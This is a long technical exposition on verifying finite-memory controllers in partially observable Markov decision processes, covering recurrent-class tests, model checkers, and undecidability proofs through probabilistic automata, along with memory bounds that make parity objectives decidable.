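Suppose the backup agent gets no progress report. In each step that the agent waits, an unfinished backup finishes with probability ½. The simplest plan is to wait k steps, rotate, and start again. This takes k + 1 memory states, numbered 0 to k. In states 0 to k − 1, the controller waits and moves to the next state. In state k, it rotates and returns to state 0.

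The requirement is still never to rotate an incomplete backup, and to rotate again and again. Starting from "writing", "running" and memory state 0, the chain can reach two groups of triples:

- 2k + 2 triples in which no data is lost. Two of them have memory state 0, one at the very start and one just after a good rotation. Each later memory state has two more, one for a finished backup and one for an unfinished one.
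- 2k + 1 triples in which the automaton is in "data lost". They follow the same cycle, but they need only one triple for memory state 0.

For k = 10 that makes 43 triples, out of 66 conceivable combinations.

The first group contains no recurrent class, because from every triple in it the agent can reach a rotation at which the backup has not finished in any of the k waiting steps, and the automaton then moves permanently to "data lost". The second group is a single recurrent class whose priorities are all 1. The test therefore gives a success probability of 0 for every k.

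That verdict is correct, but it leaves out large differences between the controllers. Each rotation returns the environment and the memory to their initial states, so each rotation is premature with probability 1/2ᵏ, independently of the others. The probability of completing N rotations without losing data is therefore (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ᴺ.

| k | Triples in the chain | Average number of rotations until data loss | Chance of surviving 1,000 rotations | Long-run success |
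|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 32 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 43 | 1,024 | 38% | 0 |
| 15 | 63 | 32,768 | 97% | 0 |
| 20 | 83 | 1,048,576 | 99.9% | 0 |

The requirement has no end date, so an agent that faces the same risk at every rotation will eventually violate it. An engineer who plans to replace the system after 1,000 rotations might still accept k = 20.

The survival figures have a simple formula only because every rotation resets the system. In general, a program can compute such figures by putting probability 1 on the starting triple and applying the transition probabilities once per step. For k = 10, a thousand rotations take 11,000 steps and fewer than a million multiplications.

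Now suppose the backup program reliably reports when it has finished. A controller with two memory states, "not ready" and "ready", can wait for the report and then rotate. Its chain has only three triples, which form one recurrent class that includes "just rotated" with priority 0. This controller succeeds almost surely, but not surely, because the model allows a backup that never finishes.

### Evidence that a controller fails

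A failed check is more useful if it shows where the controller goes wrong. When a controller fails a safety requirement with a probability threshold, a finite list of finite runs is always enough to prove it. Each run on the list breaks the safety rule, and their total probability is higher than the threshold allows.

Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid four cells wide, which sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays where it is. It starts at the left edge and must stay on the grid and off the forbidden cells with a probability above 0.7. A controller that always moves right takes the robot over the edge after four successful moves. That run alone has probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and the total probability of failure must be below 0.3, so the controller fails the check. A controller with four memory states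 passes. It moves the robot right three times, then up and down between two safe cells, which the robot reaches with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

No finite run can violate a liveness requirement, so evidence of a violation must include part of the chain's graph, such as a recurrent class whose smallest priority is odd.

### Storm, PRISM and rounding errors

Storm and PRISM are free probabilistic model checkers, programs that automate this kind of check. Both accept LTL formulas. To check the fixed-wait controller, a user can write its memory into the model as a counter from 0 to k. This leaves no choices open, so the user can declare the model to be a Markov chain.

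Both programs usually calculate with rounded numbers, which can matter when probabilities are very small. For example, when k = 20, a simple solver can compute the chance of data loss within one step, two steps and so on, until no value changes by more than one in a million. It stops after 21 rounds, just enough to cover one rotation, and reports a risk of about one in a million, although the true long-run value is 1. Doing the recurrent-class test first prevents this error because the test finds the correct value from the graph alone. Storm can also calculate with exact fractions for supported models and properties, but its developers note that this can take much longer.

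### What a verdict covers

The result for k = 10 concerns one controller. It doesn't rule out a controller that waits longer each time, for example.

The result also applies only to the model that was checked. If the backup finishes with probability 0.4 per step instead of 0.5, the chance of surviving 1,000 rotations with k = 10 drops from 38% to about 0.2%. The long-run survival probability is 0 in both cases, but the same test would have given 1 if the engineer had assumed that every backup finishes within ten steps.

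Finally, the result applies only to the requirement that was checked. The fixed-wait controller fails the full backup requirement with probability 1, yet it satisfies "rotate again and again" on every possible run. A report that a controller "passed verification" therefore means little unless it states the model and the formula.

### When the chain is too large to build

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in |S| · |M| is useful only if there are few enough pairs to list. Storm's developers say that most techniques need the full system in computer memory and involve solving "gigantic equation systems".

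Fairly large models can be checked in practice. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a laptop processor and 32 GB of memory to check controllers extracted from neural networks. Their largest model had 520,000 states, and its controllers averaged three or five memory states, depending on the extraction method. With five, the chain can have up to 2.6 million pairs. Cubing that number gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is far too many, but most pairs in such models have few successors, and solvers can exploit this. Larger controllers still take longer to check. In the worst case, verification took six times as long with the extraction method that produced bigger controllers.

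The automaton also contributes to the size, and it can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork, 2026) reduces this contribution for some requirements by replacing the single automaton with a family of small ones. A leading automaton reads the run, and each of its states has a further automaton that determines which loops through that state are acceptable. Such a family can be exponentially smaller than a deterministic parity automaton, and the check remains polynomial in the sizes of the chain and the family. However, the family is still doubly exponential for LTL formulas in the worst case.

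The environment is often the bigger problem, because people usually describe it with variables instead of listing its states, and thirty true-or-false variables already give more than a billion states. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, compares the two kinds of description for the problem of deciding whether a given finite-state controller reaches its goal with more than a given probability. If the states are listed, the problem belongs to a class within polynomial time that parallel computers can solve very fast, but if the environment is described with variables, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time, and researchers generally believe that they have no polynomial-time algorithm.

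The proof shows that checking a controller remains hard even when the controller is simple. Littman and colleagues use one that repeats a single action until it reaches the goal, in an environment without randomness. The environment's variables describe the complete memory of a computer, and the action carries out one step of its program. Checking whether the controller reaches its goal then means determining whether the program ever accepts its input.

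The controller's memory can also be the obstacle. A controller that remembers its last twenty readings, with ten possible values each, has 10²⁰ memory states, and a language model that bases its actions on thousands of words of text has far more. The usual substitute is simulation, which needs no list of states. Hudák and colleagues simulate their neural networks before extracting controllers, using 512 runs that they typically cut off after 600 steps. A test of that size on the backup controller with k = 20 would include about 14,000 rotations and have a 98.6% chance of showing no data loss, although that controller is certain to lose data eventually.

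## Why unlimited memory makes the question undecidable

The backup agent that waits a fixed number of steps before each rotation is certain to lose its data eventually. An agent that waits longer each time can keep its data forever with positive probability, but it needs unlimited memory to do so. When controllers may use unlimited memory, no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP and every parity condition, whether a suitable controller exists.

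### A backup agent that waits longer each time

As before, the agent gets no progress report, and an unfinished backup finishes with probability ½ in each step that the agent waits. Suppose the agent waits one step before the first rotation, two before the second, three before the third, and so on. The i-th rotation is then premature with probability 1/2ⁱ, and the probability that no rotation is ever premature is

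(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/16)… ≈ 0.289.

An infinite product like this one is above zero exactly when the failure probabilities have a finite sum. Here they are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. With a fixed wait, the sum is infinite.

Most of the risk comes from the first few rotations. If the waits start at 4 instead of 1, the agent keeps its data forever with probability 0.880. If they start at s, the total risk is at most 1/2ˢ⁻¹, which approaches 0 as s grows. The backup requirement therefore holds limit-surely, but not almost surely, because the first rotation always carries some risk.

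A finite-memory controller fails the requirement with probability 1, because it eventually either stops rotating or loses the data. If one succeeded with positive probability, its Markov chain would have a recurrent class that contains rotations but not "data lost". After any rotation in that class, the controller would have a positive probability of rotating again j steps later, for some j. The agent can't observe the backup's progress, so the new backup would still be unfinished at that moment with probability at least 1/2ʲ. The chain could then move from the class to "data lost", which is impossible because a chain can't leave a recurrent class.

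### Probabilistic automata

An agent that gets no progress report acts in a POMDP with a single observation. Michael Rabin introduced an equivalent model in 1963, the probabilistic automaton. It reads a word one letter at a time, and each letter moves it at random from state to state. It accepts the word with the probability that it ends in an accepting state. If π is the row of starting probabilities, Mₐ is the matrix of transition probabilities for letter a, and f is a column with 1 for each accepting state and 0 for the others, then it accepts the word a₁a₂…aₙ with probability

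π · Mₐ₁ · Mₐ₂ · … · Mₐₙ · f.

The automaton can be read as a POMDP in which the letters are actions and all states give the same observation. The controller learns nothing during the run, so it can choose all its actions in advance. A controller is then simply a word, as Fijalkow (2017) points out in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*. Choosing among words at random doesn't help, since the average acceptance probability can't be higher than that of the best word. An extra "stop" action, which leads from accepting states to a target and from all other states to a dead end, turns acceptance into reachability.

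Every probabilistic automaton is a POMDP, so an algorithm that answered a question for all POMDPs would also answer it for all probabilistic automata. Any question that is undecidable for probabilistic automata is therefore undecidable for POMDPs.

The oldest such result is that it is undecidable whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above a given number λ, which is called the threshold problem. Researchers usually credit the proof to Azaria Paz's 1971 book, but Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traces it to 1969 work by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, whom Paz had credited. Condon and Lipton sketched an independent proof in 1989, and Madani, Hanks and Condon published it in detail in a 2003 paper on planning problems.

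### From a matching puzzle to a probability threshold

One proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle played with a few kinds of tile. Each kind has a string of bits on its top half and another on its bottom half, and can be used as often as needed. The aim is to lay one or more tiles in a row so that the top halves spell the same string as the bottom halves.

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
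|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

Laying tiles 1, 3, 2, 3 solves this puzzle, because both halves then spell 101110011. No algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a solution exists. This is because tiles can encode the steps of a computer program so that a solution exists exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Rote notes that the puzzle is undecidable even with five kinds of tile.

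The following three-step reduction goes back to Alberto Bertoni in 1974. Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010) simplified it, and Fijalkow gives a short version.

The first step turns a string of bits into a probability. Take an automaton with the states "undecided", "yes" and "no". While it is undecided, it tosses a fair coin for each bit it reads. On heads it stays undecided. On tails it moves permanently to "yes" if the bit is 1 and to "no" if the bit is 0. It leaves "undecided" at the i-th bit with probability 1/2ⁱ, so it ends in "yes" with probability

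b₁/2 + b₂/4 + b₃/8 + … + bₙ/2ⁿ,

which is the string read as a binary fraction. For 101 this is ½ + ⅛ = 0.625.

The second step compares the two halves. The letters are now the tiles, and two copies of the automaton read them. One reads the top halves and ends in "yes" with probability x, while the other reads the bottom halves and ends in "yes" with probability y. A combined automaton tosses a coin at the start to choose which copy to run. It accepts if the top copy ends in "yes", or if it chose the bottom copy and that copy does not. The probability of acceptance is

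p = ½x + ½(1 − y) = ½ + (x − y)/2,

which is exactly ½ when x = y.

However, different strings have the same value as fractions if they differ only by zeros at the end. For example, tiles 1, 3, 2 spell 101110 on top and 1011100 below. Writing every 0 as 01 and every 1 as 11 prevents this, since all strings then end in 1.

The third step turns the condition that the combined automaton's acceptance probability p is exactly ½ into a threshold condition. A new automaton runs two independent copies of the combined automaton on the same tiles, and accepts if the first copy accepts and the second does not. This happens with probability p(1 − p), which is ¼ when p = ½ and smaller otherwise. Some sequence of tiles therefore reaches the threshold of ¼ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm for the threshold problem would solve every such puzzle, which no algorithm can do. Rote notes that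 the problem is also undecidable for every other fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1, whether the acceptance probability has to reach the threshold or exceed it.

The automaton has only a few states, but its belief consists of fractions that can encode a bit string of any length. Each candidate word is finite and easy to check by multiplying matrices, but there is no general limit on how long a successful word might have to be. A program that tries all words in order of length will eventually find one that exceeds the threshold if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever without proving that none does.

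### Getting arbitrarily close to 1

This reduction depends on reaching ¼ exactly, but Condon and Lipton had already shown in 1989 that no algorithm can approximate the best probability either. Gimbert and Oualhadj later showed that no algorithm can determine whether an automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This "value-1 problem" is the limit-sure question for reachability with a single observation.

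Fijalkow derives both results from one construction, which amplifies a small advantage. Suppose automaton A accepts a word w with probability x. A larger automaton uses A to play a game in rounds:

- At the start of a round, a fair coin puts the larger automaton in state L or state R.
- It then runs A on w, n times in a row. In L, the round continues only as long as A accepts every time, and in R only as long as A rejects every time. Otherwise a new round begins.
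- If the larger automaton completes all n runs in L, it wins the game. If it completes them in R, it loses.

It wins a round with probability ½xⁿ and loses it with probability ½(1 − x)ⁿ, so the odds of eventually winning are (x/(1 − x))ⁿ to 1. With x = 0.51 and n = 200, the odds are almost 3,000 to 1, but the game takes more than 10⁵⁸ rounds on average. If A accepts no word with probability above ½, losing is always at least as likely as winning, so no choice of words wins with probability above ½.

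The larger automaton can therefore accept words with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if A accepts some word with probability above ½, and otherwise it accepts no word with probability above ½. An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart would solve the threshold problem, which is undecidable, so no algorithm can compute the best probability of reaching a target in every POMDP, even to within 0.2.

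Limiting randomness doesn't make the value-1 problem decidable either. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2012) showed that it is undecidable even for automata with only one probabilistic transition. They also found an algorithm that solves it for a class of automata they call leaktight.

### Requirements that recur forever

The positive question asks only for a probability above zero, so it might seem that exact probabilities can't matter. For reachability they don't. But they do for Büchi conditions, as Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2008), in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata*, showed with an automaton that works just like the backup task. One letter corresponds to waiting and another to rotating, and λ is the probability that an unfinished backup stays unfinished for one more step. If the agent waits k₁ steps, then k₂ steps and so on, it keeps its data forever with probability

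(1 − λ^k₁)(1 − λ^k₂)(1 − λ^k₃)….

They consider a schedule with two waits of one step, four waits of two steps, eight waits of three steps, and so on. The failure probabilities add up to 2λ + 4λ² + 8λ³ + …, which is finite only if λ is below ½. With λ = 0.4, the agent keeps its data forever with probability about 1.4%. With λ = 0.5, it loses the data with probability 1, although the same transitions are possible. For a finite-memory controller, by contrast, the answer to the positive question depends only on which transitions are possible.

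Baier and colleagues use this sensitivity to prove that the positive question for Büchi conditions is undecidable. They start from a result by Madani, Hanks and Condon about an automaton A that, for some ε below ½, either accepts some word with probability at least 1 − ε or accepts every word with probability at most ε. No algorithm can always determine which is the case. This becomes a backup problem if each waiting step is replaced with a run of A on a word that the controller chooses, and the backup finishes if A accepts.

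A second condition keeps the waits short. It requires that an agent on the same schedule would lose its data with probability 1 if each attempt to finish the backup succeeded with probability only ε. If A accepts every word with probability at most ε, no schedule can both satisfy this condition and give A's backups a positive chance of surviving forever. If A accepts some word with probability at least 1 − ε, the schedule of two short waits, four longer ones and so on satisfies both conditions. This works because A's attempts using that word fail with probability at most ε, which is below ½, while attempts that succeed with probability only ε fail with probability 1 − ε, which is above ½. A single Büchi condition can express both requirements.

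The same paper proves that the almost-sure question for coBüchi conditions is undecidable. Unlimited memory can help there for a similar reason. Suppose a remote copy rescues the backup agent after every premature rotation, and the new rule is to rotate forever but prematurely only finitely often. With waits of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the expected number of premature rotations is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so the actual number is finite with probability 1. A finite-memory controller that rotates forever makes infinitely many premature rotations. (Because this rule also requires the agent to keep rotating, it is a parity condition with three priorities and not a pure coBüchi condition.)

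### Which questions an algorithm can answer

The 2013 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues collects the results for controllers with unlimited memory.

| Requirement | Almost-sure | Positive | Limit-sure | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
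| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| coBüchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Parity | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The almost-sure question remains decidable for safety, reachability and Büchi conditions because the agent only needs to track its belief support. For safety, an algorithm lists the supports and deletes those that contain an unsafe state. It then repeatedly deletes any support where every action could lead to a deleted support. The agent can stay safe if its starting support survives.

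For reachability, the algorithm looks for supports from which the agent can always keep the target reachable, whichever state it is in. The agent then chooses at random among the actions that keep the target reachable. Because there are finitely many supports, its chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps never falls below a positive constant, so it reaches the target with probability 1.

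Baier and colleagues reduce Büchi conditions to reachability by adding a final state to the model. Whenever a run leaves a target state, it moves to this final state with probability ½. A controller visits the target set infinitely often with probability 1 in the original model if and only if it reaches the final state with probability 1 in the new one.

For safety, the limit-sure and almost-sure questions have the same answer. If no controller is completely safe in a model with n states, then under every controller the system can reach an unsafe state within 2ⁿ steps. The probability of this is at least p raised to the power 2ⁿ, where p is the smallest positive transition probability. This bound is the same for all controllers, so their risk can't get arbitrarily close to zero.

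Answering the positive question for reachability requires only a search of the graph of possible transitions. If the graph contains a path to the target, a controller that picks every action at random will follow that path with positive probability. For safety, the 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues shows that it is enough to find a state that the run can reach safely and from which an agent that knew its state could always stay safe. The controller acts as if it were in that state, and has a positive probability of being right. Much the same argument works for coBüchi conditions.

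The quantitative question is undecidable even for safety. In *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol (2011) use automata in which every step has a positive chance of ending the run in a good or a bad final state. Such a run ends with probability 1, so staying safe forever is as likely as reaching a good final state. This turns questions about the exact probability of reaching a target into questions about safety.

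The threshold and value-1 questions stay undecidable even when controllers are restricted to finite memory of any size, because the undecidability proofs use only finite words. The proofs for positive Büchi and almost-sure coBüchi conditions need controllers with infinite memory, and those two questions become decidable under the same restriction.

### What undecidability means for one system

Undecidability doesn't rule out an argument made for one particular POMDP, such as those for the patch test and the backup task.

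However, no fixed list of such arguments can cover every case. Some sets of axioms prove only true statements and have proofs that a computer can check. If such a set settled the question for every POMDP, a program could decide the question by searching through all possible proofs until it found the answer. Since the question is undecidable, every such set leaves it unsettled for some POMDPs.

The threshold problem is undecidable even for some small automata. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs one with seven states and fixed transition probabilities, where only the starting distribution varies. An engineer therefore can't assume that a general algorithm exists just because a model has few states.

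A program can still list finite-memory controllers, check each one and stop when it finds one that is good enough. It can also sometimes prove that no such controller exists. For example, if no controller stays safe for a hundred steps with probability 0.99, then none stays safe forever with that probability.

### Systems with a finite lifetime

The existence question is decidable if the run has a fixed number of steps, because there are then only finitely many ways to map histories to actions. Answering it can still be very slow. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is no larger than the size of the model.

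The backup task is much easier. Suppose the agent has to make n rotations and may lose data with a total probability of at most d. If it waits k steps before each rotation, the total risk is at most n/2ᵏ. It is therefore enough to choose

k ≥ log₂(n/d).

For a million rotations and a 1% risk, n/d is 100 million and its logarithm is 26.6, so a counter that goes up to 27 is enough. The actual risk is then about 0.75%. Doubling the number of rotations, or halving the permitted risk, adds one step to each wait.

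The growing-wait controller is a poor choice for this job. If its waits start at 4, it waits about 500 billion steps over a million rotations, compared with 27 million for the fixed wait, and has about a 12% chance of losing the data.

An agent with no end date needs growing waits, but they can grow much more slowly. If it waits at least 8 + 2 log₂ i steps before the i-th rotation, that rotation is premature with probability at most 1/(256i²). These risks add up to less than 0.65% over an infinite run, and the wait before the millionth rotation is only 48 steps. The agent must count its rotations, so its memory still grows without limit, but the count needs only one more bit each time it doubles.

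## How bounded memory makes the question decidable

Some of the undecidability proofs need controllers whose memory grows without bound, which no real agent has. In their 2013 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues considered only controllers with finite memory, without fixing its size in advance. They proved that the almost-sure and positive questions are then both decidable for every parity condition.

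Their theorem concerns a POMDP with |S| states and a parity condition with d priorities. If some finite-memory controller succeeds with probability 1, then one with at most

2^(3·d·|S|)

memory states does too. The same bound holds for success with positive probability. Both questions are EXPTIME-complete, and the algorithm takes time 2^O(d·|S|).

| Question | Unlimited memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
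| Positive, Büchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure, coBüchi | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure or positive, parity | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Limit-sure, for anything beyond safety | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Quantitative | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A bound on memory makes the question decidable because it leaves only finitely many cases. The recurrent-class test does not depend on exact probabilities, so a program could list every combination of permitted actions and memory updates within the memory bound and test each one.

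Limiting the agent to finite memory can change the answer. The backup agent without a progress report has a positive chance of success only with unlimited memory, so the algorithm correctly finds that no suitable finite-memory controller exists.

### A requirement for which the belief support is not enough

Tracking the belief support is enough for almost-sure reachability and Büchi conditions, but Chatterjee and colleagues show that it is not enough for coBüchi conditions. In their small example, the run moves from a start state to one of six states with equal probability. All six look the same to the agent, which can take action a or b.

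| State | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X or Z, ½ each | X or Z, ½ each |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′, ½ each | X′ or Z′, ½ each |

The run must visit Y and Y′ only finitely often.

Under each action, every one of the six states can be reached in one step from at least one of them. So once the support contains all six, it always will, whatever the agent does. A controller that uses only the support must then treat every step alike, so it can always choose a, always choose b, or choose randomly between them. All three fail with probability 1, because each produces a chain in which all six states form a single recurrent class. In the long run, the agent spends 40% of its steps in Y or Y′ if it always chooses a or always chooses b, and a third of them there if it chooses by a fair coin.

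Alternating a and b succeeds with probability 1 and needs only two memory states. If the hidden state is X when a is next, the run alternates between X and X′ forever. If it is Z′, the run alternates between Z′ and Z forever. From every other combination of hidden state and next action, the run is already in Y or Y′ or reaches one of them in one step. It then enters one of the two loops with probability ½, and otherwise returns to Y or Y′ two steps later. The run makes 4/3 visits to Y and Y′ on average, and none once it is in a loop.

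The agent never finds out that it has entered a loop. Twenty steps after the run reaches the six states, the probability that it is still outside both loops is below 0.07%, but the support still contains all six states.

The three support-based controllers fail even when the agent can see violations. In a second version of the example, Y and Y′ lead with probability ⅓ to an extra state B, which the agent can recognise and from which the run returns to the six states. The requirement is now to visit B only finitely often. Of the four controllers, only alternation satisfies it. If the run can never leave B, alternation avoids B forever with probability ⅔, while the other three controllers reach B with probability 1.

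### Merging memory states

The proof starts with any successful finite-memory controller, however large, and shrinks it. For each memory state m in the Markov chain that the controller forms with the POMDP, one records two facts about every hidden state s:

- whether the pair (s, m) belongs to a recurrent class;
- which sets of priorities occur in the recurrent classes that the chain can reach from (s, m).

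The construction then merges memory states that have the same record, and the new controller also tracks the belief support. In each merged state, the new controller chooses uniformly at random from the actions the original controller might have taken in any of the states merged into it, and it chooses its next memory state in the same way.

Playing more actions is risky. If the two memory states of the alternating controller were merged, the result would be a coin toss between a and b, which fails. But their records differ:

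| Next action | Hidden states in a recurrent class | Other hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| a | X, Z′ | X′, Z, Y, Y′ |
| b | X′, Z | X, Z′, Y, Y′ |

A wasteful controller might count from 0 to 999 over and over, playing a on even counts and b on odd ones. All the even counts have one record and all the odd counts have the other, so merging counts with the same record reduces the thousand memory states to two, plus one for the start.

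Merging never breaks a successful controller. Suppose the record lists the current hidden state s as recurrent, and the merged controller takes some action. At least one of the original memory states with this record also allowed that action. In the original chain, s and that memory state formed a pair in a recurrent class. A chain cannot leave a recurrent class, so the next pair was in the same class. The new record therefore lists the next hidden state as recurrent too, with the same set of priorities, and the run meets only priorities in that set from then on.

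The merged controller can also do everything the original could. From every pair in its chain, it can reach a pair that the record lists as recurrent, and because the chain is finite, it does so with probability 1. After that, every priority in the set remains reachable, so each recurs forever. The merged controller may move between several of the original recurrent classes, but these all have the same priorities.

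The reachable recurrent classes of the old and new chains therefore have the same sets of priorities. If every such set in the old chain has an even minimum, so does every set in the new one. Similarly, if the old chain has a positive chance of success, the new one does too.

The argument works only if the chain is finite. The backup agent whose waits keep growing never returns to an earlier memory state, so its chain has no recurrent classes to record.

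### Counting the records

With two priorities, a merged memory state stores six bits for each hidden state. One bit records whether the hidden state is in the support, and another records whether it is recurrent. The other four record which priority sets remain reachable, with one bit for each of the four subsets of the two priorities. This gives at most 2^(6·|S|) memory states. The example has seven states including the start, so the bound allows about 4.4 trillion memory states, although two are enough.

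The direct count grows too fast as the number of priorities increases. A set of d priorities has 2^d subsets, so each hidden state would need 2 + 2^d bits, or 66 bits for six priorities. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this growth by first turning the parity condition into a coBüchi condition on a larger POMDP.

For the almost-sure question, the larger POMDP consists of about d/2 copies of the original, and the agent can't tell which copy it is in. The run starts in the copy with the highest number. In copy i,

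- a visit to a priority below 2i moves the run down one copy with probability ½;
- a visit to priority 2i ends the run in success with probability ½;
- a visit to priority 2i + 1 counts as bad, and the run must make only finitely many of these.

If the smallest recurring priority is even, the run either ends in success or settles in a copy where no bad visits recur. If it is odd, say 2i + 1, the run has a positive chance of settling in copy i, where bad visits recur forever. The conversion can therefore change the probability of success, but not whether that probability is 1. The bound becomes 6 bits for each of about |S|·d/2 states, or about 3·d·|S| bits in total. For six priorities, that is 18 bits per hidden state instead of 66.

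A similar construction converts the positive question to a Büchi condition. It chooses the copy at random at the start, and a visit to a priority too low for that copy ends the run in failure with probability ½.

### The larger POMDP that the algorithm solves

Trying every controller up to the bound would take doubly exponential time, because the bound allows exponentially many memory states and the number of controllers is exponential in the number of memory states. The algorithm avoids this by building one exponentially large POMDP in which the agent chooses its next memory state as it would an action.

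In rough outline, the construction for an almost-sure coBüchi condition has the agent observe the new support after each ordinary action and mark some of the hidden states in it. A mark means that, if the marked state is the true one, the run will never visit a bad state again. The agent may take an action only if that action could not lead from any marked state to a bad state, and it must then mark every state the action could have reached from a marked state. Breaking either rule sends the run permanently to a losing state. The rules apply to every marked state because the agent doesn't know which state is the true one.

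The agent succeeds if it never breaks a rule and the true state is eventually a marked one, with probability 1. In the six-state example,

- marking X and Z′ allows action a, after which the agent must mark X′ and Z, which allows action b;
- marking X and X′ together rules out both actions, because a leads from X′ to Y′ and b leads from X to Y;
- marking nothing breaks no rule, but then the run never reaches a marked state;
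- marking only X and X′ in turn breaks no rule either, but a run that goes back and forth between Z and Z′ never reaches a marked state.

Only the choice in the first line passes both tests, and it gives the alternating controller.

Since the agent sees the support and its own marks, it needs no further memory in the larger POMDP. An algorithm can first delete the situations in which every action risks breaking a rule, in linear time, and then solve an almost-sure reachability problem in quadratic time. Both times are relative to the size of the larger POMDP, which is exponential in the size of the original.

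At about the same time, and independently, Nain and Vardi found an algorithm for finite-memory controllers in related games. Theirs takes doubly exponential time.

### Memory in bits and search time

Storing one of 2^(3·d·|S|) memory states takes 3·d·|S| bits. For two priorities, that gives:

| Hidden states | Bits | Possible memory states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 11 | 66 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ |
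| 100 | 600 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 6 million | a number with 1.8 million digits |

Six million bits are 750 kilobytes, which almost any device can hold. The search is the hard part because each extra hidden state adds only six bits of storage but multiplies the number of possible memory states by 64. A program that examined a billion memory states per second would need 37 years for ten hidden states and more than 2,300 years for eleven.

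The bit count covers only the memory that changes as the agent runs. The controller also has fixed rules that give an action and an update for each memory state. A table of these rules could be exponentially large, so a small memory doesn't guarantee a small program.

Some problems need a lot of memory. Suppose an agent faces one of six hidden clocks, chosen at random, with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions. Each clock starts at position 1, moves one position per step and returns to 0 after its last position. The agent sees nothing. It can wait or press a button. Pressing reaches the target if the clock is at 0 and fails permanently otherwise. To succeed with probability 1, the agent has to press when all six clocks would be at 0, which first happens after 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 − 1 = 30,029 steps.

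A controller with fewer than 30,030 memory states can't do this, because it would have to repeat a memory state before its first press. Removing the steps between the two visits to that state gives a shorter sequence that the controller could also follow, in which it presses too early for at least one clock. So a POMDP with 44 states (41 clock positions, a start, a target and a failure state) needs 30,030 memory states, which still fit into 15 bits. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger had already shown in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that the memory needed for almost-sure reachability can grow exponentially with the number of states, so no algorithm could solve every case with a small controller.

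### The first implementations

The 2016 journal version by Chatterjee and colleagues adds heuristics and an implementation. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways to make the records smaller. If a controller satisfies a coBüchi condition almost surely, all its recurrent classes contain only good states, so the four bits for priority sets are always the same and the program can drop them. The program also needs no marks for states outside the current support.

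Each hidden state is then outside the support, in it and unmarked, or in it and marked. Ten hidden states give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, instead of 1.2 × 10¹⁸. More importantly, the running time is now exponential in the size of the largest support that can occur, rather than in the total number of states.

The Java program ran on a computer with a 2 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. The times below are for deciding whether a finite-memory controller exists and constructing it if it does.

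| Task | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle: supply two space stations for ever, bump into them only finitely often | 11 | 0.07 s |
| The same, with a longer route | 13 | 0.24 s |
| The same, with a still longer route | 15 | 1.01 s |
| Rover: keep finding fuel by sampling rocks | 3,921 | 15 s |
| Maze C: visit areas A and D for ever, B and C only finitely often | 116 | 1.2 s |
| Maze B: the same requirement | 258 | 668 s |

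The rover problem has fifteen times as many states as maze B, but the program solved it 45 times faster. The rover knows where it is, and only the rocks' quality is hidden. The robot in the maze starts at an unknown location and gets no feedback outside the four marked areas, so its support can be large. Without the heuristics, the program failed on all the examples.

These results are more than a decade old, and the models were small even then. But they show that the exponential bound is a poor predictor of how long a particular problem will take to solve, which depends more on the amount of uncertainty than on the number of states.

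### Why probability thresholds stay undecidable

Merging memory states preserves which recurrent classes are possible, but not how likely the run is to end up in each. If one of two merged memory states takes a risky action and the other a safe one, the merged controller takes each with equal probability. It can still succeed if the original could, but possibly with a much smaller probability. The proof therefore gives no memory bound for a requirement such as "succeed with probability at least 0.99".

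No proof can give a computable bound on the memory a controller needs. With such a bound, an algorithm could settle the threshold question by checking only controllers up to that size, but the question is undecidable even for finite-memory controllers. This matters in practice because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a finite-memory controller's performance depends heavily on its memory size, yet no algorithm can determine the smallest sufficient size in general.

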